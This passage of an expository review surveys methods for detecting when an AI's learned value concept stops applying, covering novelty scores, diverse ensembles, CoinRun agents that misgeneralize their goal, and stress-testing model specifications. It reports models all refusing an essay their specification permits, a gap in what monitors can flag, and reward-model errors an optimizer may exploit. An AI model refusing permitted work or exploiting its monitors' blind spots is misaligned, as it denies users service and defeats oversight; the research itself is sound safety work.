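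*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also pursue reward in a world with infinitely many states and no way to start again. For the original problem of avoiding catastrophe, it tightens the limit on questions, though its limit on regret shrinks slightly more slowly than the earlier one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits on regret and on the share of steps with questions both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Reducing these limits tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and 10²² times as many with ten. A real agent may do better than these upper limits, but the guarantee is of little practical use when a situation takes many numbers to describe.

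The agent can instead use Bayesian inference to decide when to ask, as Cohen and Hutter did in 2020. This usually requires the agent to start with a set of possible worlds that includes the true one, or something close to it, and the calculations can be intractable. Plaut and colleagues add that the reward guarantees in this earlier work cover only the agent's performance from the state it has reached, so a robot that has already crashed could count as successful if it does as well as a crashed robot can.

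The mentor only has to show what they would do, without knowing any probabilities or acting optimally. But the agent's safety is measured against the mentor's, so an agent with almost no regret is still dangerous if its mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. People facing a splintered concept may also not know the answer themselves, and no bound on the number of questions can fix that.

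### Where a splintered concept breaks the assumptions

Each guarantee depends on an assumption that a splintered value concept can violate.

| Positive result | Assumption | How splintering can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour OOD detection | Unfamiliar inputs lie some distance from familiar ones | A misleading explanation can look just like the faithful ones in training |
| OOD detection with finitely many familiar distributions | One rule is nearly best for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike | If the two kinds of explanation look the same, any rule must misjudge one of them |
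| True answers from an honest, capable system | People and the system describe the world with the same variables | The system may know about palladium when its overseers have no such concept |
| KWIK learning by elimination | The correct rule is on the list | If palladium is what matters, all four rules accept a vanadium-filled rube and the machine doesn't ask |
| Bayesian agents with a mentor | The true world, or one close to it, is among those considered | The feature that splits the concept may be missing from every world considered |
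| Novelty checks with a mentor | Similar situations allow similar actions, and the mentor's policy is fixed | A small change may separate two features, or the mentor may revise what "happy" means |

Plaut and colleagues discuss how local generalization could fail. Suppose the risk of cancer rises abruptly once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. An agent that compares spots by size alone would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same. They argue that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only a measure of distance, not the encoding. But that measure still has to reflect the threshold. If neither the designers nor the agent has discovered that 3 mm matters, the new spot will look familiar and the agent may not ask.

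## Experiments with scores that measure how unfamiliar an input is

How well a novelty check works depends on how it measures distance. Developers usually base this measure on a network they have already trained for another purpose, computing a novelty score from its internal numbers. Most experiments use image classifiers.

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features, then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The main novelty scores use the outputs of different stages of this process. In the table, z_c is the logit of class c, p_c is its probability and f is the list of features. For every score, a higher value means a less familiar input.

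| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − max p_c | How unsure the classifier is among the classes it knows |
| Energy | −log ∑ exp(z_c) | How small the logits are overall |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ_c) | How far the features are from the nearest class mean μ_c |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖f − f_k‖ | How far the features are from those of the k-th closest training example, f_k |
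| Likelihood | −log p(x) | How improbable the input x is under a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training data |

The matrix C measures how much the features vary within a class, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that varies little. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which MSP discards. For example, logits of 10 and 7 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 1, but their energies are about −10 and −4. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also describes training a model to reproduce familiar inputs and measuring how badly it reproduces a new one.

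### An airplane scored by a cat-dog classifier

Suppose a classifier has two features. The first averages −2 for cats and 2 for dogs, with a variance of 1. The second averages 0 for both animals, with a variance of 0.25. The logit for "dog" is the first feature, and the logit for "cat" is its negative.

| Photograph | Features | MSP score | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.007 | −2.5 | 1.25 |
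| Airplane | 3 and 2 | 0.002 | −3.0 | 17 |

The classifier assigns a 99.8% probability to the airplane being a dog. By MSP and energy, the airplane is more familiar than the real dog. Its Mahalanobis distance correctly marks it as unfamiliar, because (3 − 2)²/1 + (2 − 0)²/0.25 = 17, and 16 of that comes from the second feature. But the classifier can separate cats from dogs without the second feature, so training may never produce it. Without that feature, the airplane's distance is only 1, which is normal for a dog.

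### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better formula can't solve this problem. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, while scores based on features measure how far the features are from those seen in training. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training only on known classes doesn't require a classifier to learn the information needed to tell.

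In one experiment, a small network learned to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, and was then tested on dogs. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had the same trouble. To estimate how much of the error a better formula could remove, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, though it was trained on unfamiliar examples that no real detector would have. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the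 combinations that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

Scores based on logits rated some familiar images as unfamiliar and some unfamiliar images as familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier justifiably gives no single label high confidence. When the familiar images were all of this kind, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs. With MSP as the score, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones across 14 models and three unfamiliar sets.

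In one of the language examples, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did not flag about 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. This result is less damaging than it looks, because the caption pairs involve the same three relations as the training data (one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or does neither). The model's concept may well apply to them, in which case flagging them would have been a mistake.

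A generative model estimates the probability of the input itself. This appears to avoid these problems, but a familiar input can also be improbable. If a training set contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that tracks breeds will assign each dog a probability 100 times lower than each cat, even though both animals are familiar.

A second example from Li and colleagues shows that a more accurate generative model can be a worse detector. Familiar inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the mean far below zero ranks larger numbers as less familiar. That is the best possible ranking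 here, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

### Larger models, epistemic uncertainty and example outliers

Larger networks did better in these experiments but still missed many unfamiliar images. At the 95% threshold, MSP accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar with ResNet-18, a small image network, and 56% with a far larger network pre-trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues estimated that more than 5% error would remain with any formula applied to the large network's features, and the best existing score had a much higher error than that. Some of the best results also came from networks whose pre-training had included the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Such broad training helps by making fewer things unfamiliar, so it offers little help with a case that no training set contains.

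Measuring epistemic uncertainty did not fix the problem either. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a classifier on airplanes, dogs and trucks while tracking the range of weights for that layer that fit the data. As they added data, this range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse. This happened because more examples of dogs and trucks settle where the boundary between them lies, which makes the classifier more confident everywhere, including on inputs that are neither.

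Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees unfamiliar examples. This improved detection on most of the sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the natural images used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered photographs of familiar objects, such as blurred or noisy ones. For a value concept, a similar result would mean more warnings about bad judgements but fewer good judgements in new circumstances.

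The results of adding an explicit class for "anything else" depended just as heavily on the training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network was good at assigning bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but bad at assigning hamsters and mice to it, since they are more like porcupines.

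### The training recipe changes which score works

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether improving a classifier also improves detection, as these results might suggest. It compared 56 versions of one network design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. It ran 21 detectors on each version against eight sets of unfamiliar images.

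Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76.19%, then declined as accuracy rose further. The decline was small on average (a rank correlation of −0.08), but the drop was much larger for some detectors. Recipes that blend training images or otherwise regularize the network heavily tend to compress its features and narrow the range of its largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. The decline doesn't contradict the gains from scaling, because Krumpl and colleagues held the network's size and training images fixed.

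The pairing of training recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Only the type of unfamiliar input accounted for more, at 34%. Several of the highest-ranking detectors did best on the standard recipe, which researchers had probably used to develop them. Methods that use distances or statistics of the features were usually more consistent across recipes. A developer who retrains a model therefore can't assume that the previous detector still works on it.

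Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether each score detects unfamiliar inputs or just the classifier's mistakes. The GRAM detector uses statistics of features from several layers of the network. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | Unfamiliar against correctly classified | Unfamiliar against misclassified | Misclassified against correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
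| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

GRAM is the best of the three at detecting novelty but no better than chance at detecting errors on familiar images. MSP is good at detecting these errors but often fails to distinguish them from novel inputs. Guérin and colleagues pointed out that users usually care about wrong answers, so this failure could be useful for monitoring a value concept, at least when the model is unsure of the cases it gets wrong.

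### Agents that receive a stream of observations

An agent receives observations in sequence and influences what it sees next, so a detector can also look for changes in how events unfold. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes states that an agent rarely met in training from environments where familiar actions have different effects. In a simulated walking robot, a detector based on the agent's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.877 for rare states but 0.376, worse than guessing, for altered physical parameters. The paper's own detector, which learned what normally follows each state, scored 0.936 and 0.860 on the same two tests.

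*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent landing a simulated spacecraft, introducing one of nine faults partway through each flight. Averaged over the faults, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.649 and a density estimate had 0.730. The best detector, which measured how badly a model of the simulator predicted the next state, had 0.874.

One fault, which resembles splintering, shuffled some of the observed quantities in time and so broke their normal correlations with the others. A detector that summarized short stretches of the flight caught this fault almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The result is encouraging for concepts whose features visibly stop occurring together, but it may overstate how well the detector would work on them, because shuffled readings jump from one moment to the next, whereas a red, furred cube stays the same.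 The best scores were much lower for delayed observations (0.697) and for a fault that changed the effects of a single action (0.636).

A good AUROC didn't guarantee a timely alarm either. On average, the best detector took 272 of the flight's remaining 334 steps to raise one. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score it gave to ordinary flights, which prevented most false alarms but meant that many faulty flights didn't reach the threshold until late.

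### From objects to values

A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score another model's outputs, so it contains a learned value concept. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) applied the energy score to a reward model that compares summaries of English texts. For two summaries with rewards r₀ and r₁, the score is −log(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)).

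They translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, and the energy score distinguished these cases from the English ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Translating only the texts barely affected accuracy, and the AUROC was 0.63. The score was somewhat better at detecting the shift that lowered accuracy more.

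One difficulty with the formula is that training on comparisons fixes only the difference between r₀ and r₁, so adding the same amount to both changes the energy without changing any preference. Two bad summaries of an ordinary English text could also get low rewards and so look unfamiliar. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues replaced, added or deleted random words in the summaries. The reward model was most overconfident when the damage was slight, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. Its confidence fell to match only when the damage was heavy.

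Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, tested a reward model that picked the better response in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of reasoning comparisons, which covered mathematics and code. They treated chat as familiar and reasoning as unfamiliar, and added a small classifier to the reward model to tell the two apart. A language model wrote the unfamiliar examples used to train the classifier. The classifier was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% when trained on real reasoning examples.

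This would be useful, since a developer could ignore the reward model's scores on code. But the classifier had learned in advance what sort of input to reject, so it is not a pure novelty score. It detects a change of topic, so it would flag a reasoning answer even if the reward model had scored it correctly. It would be unlikely to flag a chat answer that pleases people by flattering them rather than helping them, because the topic is still chat.

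In another test, a little closer to values, Abbas and colleagues trained a classifier on harmless responses and on harmful ones from a single category, nonviolent unethical behaviour. They then tried to detect responses from other categories of harm. For sexual content, drugs and weapons, MSP had an AUROC of 0.72 and energy 0.66. For discrimination and hate speech, the figures were 0.54 and 0.59. This test also measures only whether the scores detect a new kind of harm, not whether the classifier's learned concept of harm still gives the right answer.

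### Which breakdowns a novelty score can catch

A novelty score that responds to colour would give a false alarm on the repainted car from the opening section. A score computed from the text of the misleading explanation would probably miss the concept's breakdown in that case.

Whether a score can flag the wolf on grass depends on the classifier's features. If they record only white or green backgrounds, the photograph matches the foxes exactly and no score based on those features can flag it. A network with richer features might register a wolf's shape on a green background as a new combination, but the score would rise enough only if it gave that combination enough weight among hundreds of irrelevant ones. A being without continuity of experience might well be strange enough to trigger a flag, but the flag would look the same as the one for the car and wouldn't show whether people have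 an answer to give.

Despite these problems, there is still a good case for using novelty scores. They take little computation, and developers can add them to a finished model without retraining it, because MSP and energy use only numbers the classifier already computes and distances need only stored statistics or examples. Unlike Armstrong's method and Inverse Reward Design, they also need no list of hypotheses, so a score computed from rich enough features can react to lava even if nobody anticipated it. They can also detect large changes extremely well. For the spacecraft's noisy or missing sensor readings, the best AUROC was at least 0.998.

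That is a strong argument for using a novelty score as a first filter, provided that nobody takes the absence of a warning as evidence that the concept still applies. Benchmark figures may also overstate how well the scores work, and none of these tests involved a system searching for inputs that a score would rate as familiar. Even for large changes in input, a score needs to be tested on the model in question. When Abbas and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to a classifier trained on toxic and harmless online comments, MSP had an AUROC of 0.41, so it tended to rate the mathematics as more familiar than the comments.

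## Experiments with several hypotheses that fit the same training data

A disagreement signal worked for the red, furred cube because someone had already written out the rival rules. A neural network comes with no such list, so researchers have to train several models, or several parts of one model, to learn different rules.

### Why ordinary ensembles agree

The obvious approach is to train an ensemble of models on the same task from different random starting points, but the models tend to learn the same rule. The usual training procedure favours simple features, and a new starting point doesn't change which feature is simplest. If colour is easier to learn than shape, every model will probably sort by colour, and the ensemble will confidently classify a red egg as a rube. Ensembles of reward models can share errors in the same way, and an optimizer may then exploit those errors.

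*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients.

One experiment tested ensembles on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The training set excluded waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, an ensemble of two networks was right 34.8% of the time. Using some labelled new photographs to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

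### Training heads to differ

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head is a hypothesis. All of them learn to reproduce the training labels, but they also receive a collection of new inputs without labels, and training penalizes them if their predictions on these inputs are related. The total loss is

∑ L(f_i) + λ₁ ∑ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ ∑ KL(p_i ‖ p).

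L(f_i) is the ordinary loss of head i on the labelled data. I(f_i, f_j) is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I = ∑ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of new inputs on which one head answers a and the other answers b. The last term of the loss compares how often a head gives each answer, p_i, with how often the developers expect each answer, p. The weights of the two penalties are λ₁ and λ₂.

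Suppose the sorting machine has labels for red cubes and blue eggs, and receives an unlabelled heap with equal numbers of red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. One head sorts by colour. The table gives the penalty for each of four rules the other head might follow. A 1 means "rube".

| Other head's rule | Red cube | Red egg | Blue cube | Blue egg | Mutual information | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
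| Colour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite of colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always "rube" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

If both heads use colour, they both answer 1 for half the heap and both answer 0 for the other half, so the mutual information is log(0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)) = log 2, or about 0.69. If one uses colour and the other shape, each pair of answers occurs a quarter of the time, as it would if the answers were independent, so the penalty is zero.

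Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information rather than just rewarding disagreement, because a head that gives the opposite of colour disagrees with a colour head about every object but still depends only on colour. The imbalance penalty excludes the head that always answers "rube". Both heads' rules also contradict the old labels, but a network that can tell the new heap from the old one, perhaps by the lighting, could apply them to the new heap alone.

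To choose a head, DivDis then ranks the new inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, gets labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. In the sorting example, the label of a single red egg would determine which head to keep. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though a single label was enough in one experiment.

DivDis had an accuracy of 82.4% on the hardest combination of bird and background. It reached 90.4% on tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods. Its results on photographs of celebrities were weaker. When developers tuned the methods for the hardest subgroup, DivDis reached 55.0% on that subgroup and another method reached 81.1%, although that method fell to 40.6% when they tuned for average accuracy.

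### Training one model after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models in sequence, a method they call D-BAT. The first model learns in the ordinary way. The next one also fits the labels, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs:

A(x) = −log(p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)).

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model assigns to answer 0 for input x, and so on. Suppose the first model gives a red egg a 90% chance of being a rube. If the next model also gives 90%, the penalty is −log 0.18, or about 1.71. If it gives 10%, the penalty is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two yes-or-no features, that the next model will use only shape if the first uses only colour and the unlabelled data mixes colours and shapes in new ways.

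In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. An ordinary model got 12.3% of the test digits right, and the better of two D-BAT models got 90.2%. Another experiment joined a picture of a 0 or a 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit matched the vehicle throughout training, but only the vehicle determined the correct answer in the test. An ordinary model scored 50.0%, no better than chance. D-BAT scored 73.3% when the unlabelled images also showed cars and trucks, but only 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

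These experiments test whether one of the models learns the right rule, but a detector needs the models to disagree when a concept no longer applies. Pagliardini and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained ordinary and D-BAT ensembles of four models on five classes of photographs, then showed them photographs of other things. The ordinary ensembles often gave one of the known classes a probability above 90%, whereas most of the probabilities from D-BAT were below 70%. Accuracy on familiar photographs was nearly the same (92% for ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT). However, D-BAT had also trained on unlabelled photographs from five more classes, so, as in outlier exposure, its training included some images outside the known classes.

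### Smiles, words and coins

Aligned AI, where Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman work, released HappyFaces, a test based on Armstrong's toy system for faces and words. As in the toy system, the face and the word always match in the labelled images but conflict in some unlabelled ones. A method has to produce one classifier for expressions and one for words without being told which images contain a conflict.

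A method that learns only the words scores 75% on average, because it gets all the words right and half the expressions. The test is harder when few images have a word that conflicts with the expression. DivDis does best when about half the unlabelled images contain a conflict, while Aligned AI reported that its own approach scored 92.5% when only 10% did. That approach still needs a collection of images, so it couldn't detect the conflict in the first sad face with "HAPPY" written on it.

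*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to an agent. The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. Their own agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), started with the same kind of training. It then explored 50 of the new levels without reward, saving images from the first 50 steps of each. It compared these with the training images to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

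A person could then pick the correct reward function by looking at one high-scoring image for each, which amounts to a single bit of feedback. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen reward function in place of a real reward. A "prudent" version had no human feedback and maximized the average of the two reward functions.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
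|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one bit of feedback | 71.70% |

The random agent is a useful baseline because many coins lie on the way to the right. The standard agent outperformed it by 3.63 percentage points, the prudent agent by 9.92 and the agent with feedback by 16.20. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while ACE went back for the coin.

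The experiment is good evidence that one answer from a person can correct a misgeneralized goal, but weaker evidence about how well ACE works in general. The standard agent had no preview of the new levels and no extra training in them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having two hypotheses. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it finds its hypotheses, and Aligned AI has a commercial interest in the result. The experiment also began with the new levels already collected, whereas CoinRun agents that request help have to notice the problem in the middle of a level.

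### How much depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and D-BAT and found that each works best with a different mixture of new data. For example, if the sorting machine's heap contains all four kinds of object, colour and shape give independent answers, which is ideal for DivDis, but D-BAT penalizes this pair of rules because they agree about half the objects. If the heap contains only red eggs and blue cubes, the two rules disagree about every object. That is ideal for D-BAT, but the mutual information is now log 2, so DivDis penalizes the pair it ought to find.

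Benoit and colleagues measure this with the spurious ratio, the share of new inputs on which the misleading rule gives the right answer. It is 0.5 in the first heap and 0 in the second. In experiments with digits joined to cars and trucks, DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 0, and accuracy dropped by as much as 30 percentage points at other ratios. Developers can't calculate this ratio directly because they lack the necessary labels.

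As the ratio approaches 1, both methods do no better than chance, because the new data no longer separates the two rules. This is a problem for a detector because when a value concept first starts to splinter, the strange cases are likely to be a handful among thousands of ordinary ones, so the ratio will be close to 1 when an early warning would be most useful.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of network. On standard image tests, using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. In a constructed example, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. After a change to only the unlabelled images, the simple network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 reached 77.0%.

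Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two hypotheses. On the bird photographs, with a network that was not the best available, D-BAT scored 57.1% with either two models or five. DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and it did worse still with many more. These scores assume that someone always picks the best hypothesis, so asking a person better questions would not have raised them.

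Variety alone is unlikely to help much, for a mathematical reason. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n new inputs with two possible answers each, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses of which any two agree on at most half the inputs and none gets more than half the answers right. For four new objects, that allows seven different rules, all no better than guessing. A flexible network can represent any of them, just as it can represent grue-like rules. Training has to favour rules that people would consider reasonable, and forcing the rules to differ doesn't do this.

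The limits are probably less severe for a detector than for a classifier, because a difference between two hypotheses' predictions can be a useful warning even if both hypotheses are wrong, as long as they differ about the feature that matters.

### Searching for levels where two goals differ

Developers who can create new training levels can search for ones where the hypotheses conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this during training. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible expected reward there minus the agent's own. An adversary selects levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them until its worst-case regret is as low as possible.

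Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of levels. If a mouse that always runs to that corner earns 1 in those levels and 0 in the rest, its average reward is 0.99, so ordinary training provides little pressure to correct it. An adversary would choose only the other 1% of levels, where the mouse's regret is 1. The paper proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will also come within ε of the best possible reward after the shift, provided that the new levels are among those the adversary can choose.

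In simulated mazes, agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels separated the cheese from the corner. When the misleading goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. The most flexible adversary, which was given the best achievable score for each level, prevented the problem even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

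Without that information, the adversary had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results. In a more complex maze with keys and chests, this did worse than random sampling because the agent seldom did well enough by chance to show how much reward it was missing. If training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if it could create them by editing other levels.

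The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, as the paper acknowledges. It is therefore useful only for conflicts that developers could judge if they saw them.

### Disagreement about written principles

AI companies also give language models written principles, often called constitutions or model specifications. These principles can fail to give guidance in new cases, just as learned rules can. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by comparing the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

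The researchers took 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers kept a varied set of 300,000. Another model then scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

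Disagreement is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value, calculated across the twelve models' scores. If six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence.

To see whether this revealed faults in the principles, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models voted on each answer, including OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five being checked. All five models failed the check in 0.7% of scenarios with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with high disagreement. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. For example, one rule tells models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict information that could be dangerous,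 so both helping and refusing may break a rule.

Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which cases people should read first, but it is far from proof of a fault. At least one model passed in about nine out of ten high-disagreement scenarios. The judges were not very consistent, with pairs agreeing on 68% to 77% of answers and an overall agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

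*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) gave different models the same principles and asked which of two responses each principle favoured. The models agreed with each other 72.2% of the time, but a single model agreed with itself on repeated runs only 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models could therefore come from inconsistency within each one, so it makes sense to ask every model more than once.

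Disagreement between models can also reflect differences in ability. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had models label real conversations according to detailed written rules. When the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with the much stronger Opus 4.6, Nano was flagging too much in 93% of cases, often because it had matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exceptions. Disagreements among three leading models were more informative, since many of the 191 that remained concerned a few gaps in the rules, such as role-play about real people and slurs in educational material.

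### What the models would fail to disagree about

Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which the OpenAI models all behaved alike and, according to the judges, all broke the specification. A user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and every model refused, although the specification requires them to present any point of view on request. People may well think the refusals were right, but either way, a detector based on disagreement between the models would not have flagged them.

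Different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Disagreement between models may therefore become a less reliable signal as models improve.

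An ensemble can be more useful as an alarm than as a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine out of ten of the vote's errors, some model had given the correct answer. An alarm triggered by a single dissenting model would have flagged these errors, but it would also have gone off whenever one weak model made a mistake.

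Legal questions have correct answers that at least some models can learn, but a value concept may split along a distinction that appears in none of their training data. If language models had existed before heart transplants, they would all have learned from text in which a stopped heart meant death. If asked about a transplant patient, models from a dozen companies might well have agreed that the surgeon had killed someone.

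## Experiments with agents and language models that ask when unsure

Most experiments with systems that ask for clarification use the same loop. The system estimates its uncertainty, asks a question if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and then acts on the answer.

Each step can fail. Suppose the sorting machine receives a red, furred cube. If it sorts only by colour, its estimated uncertainty will be low. Even if the estimate is higher, the developers may have set the threshold for asking too high. The machine may ask only after dropping the cube in a bin, or its question may leave out the right answer. It may also misinterpret the reply, for instance by taking "that one is a blegg" to mean that all cubes are bleggs.

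### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested asking for help when unsure on a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. They ran the agent on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever it asked for help, a second agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved, chose its next action in place of a human overseer.

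Five of the triggers used the probabilities that the agent assigned to its possible actions. They measured the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the action the agent had picked, the logit of that action, and the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. The thresholds were based on values recorded during training. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was in the lowest 20% of those recorded.

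With each of the five triggers, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no trigger was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. With a threshold that would have made it ask on 20% of training steps, it also asked on about 20% of steps in the new levels, so moving the coin had barely changed how often it was unsure.

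Two more triggers used Deep SVDD, a method that learns to map training observations into a small sphere and scores a new observation's novelty by its distance from the centre. It did better than the action probabilities when applied to the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels.

An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than agents using the five triggers based on action probabilities, and about as well as one using Deep SVDD. Random questions are spread over the whole level, so some probably come early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin. Better results with help are therefore not evidence that the agent noticed anything wrong.

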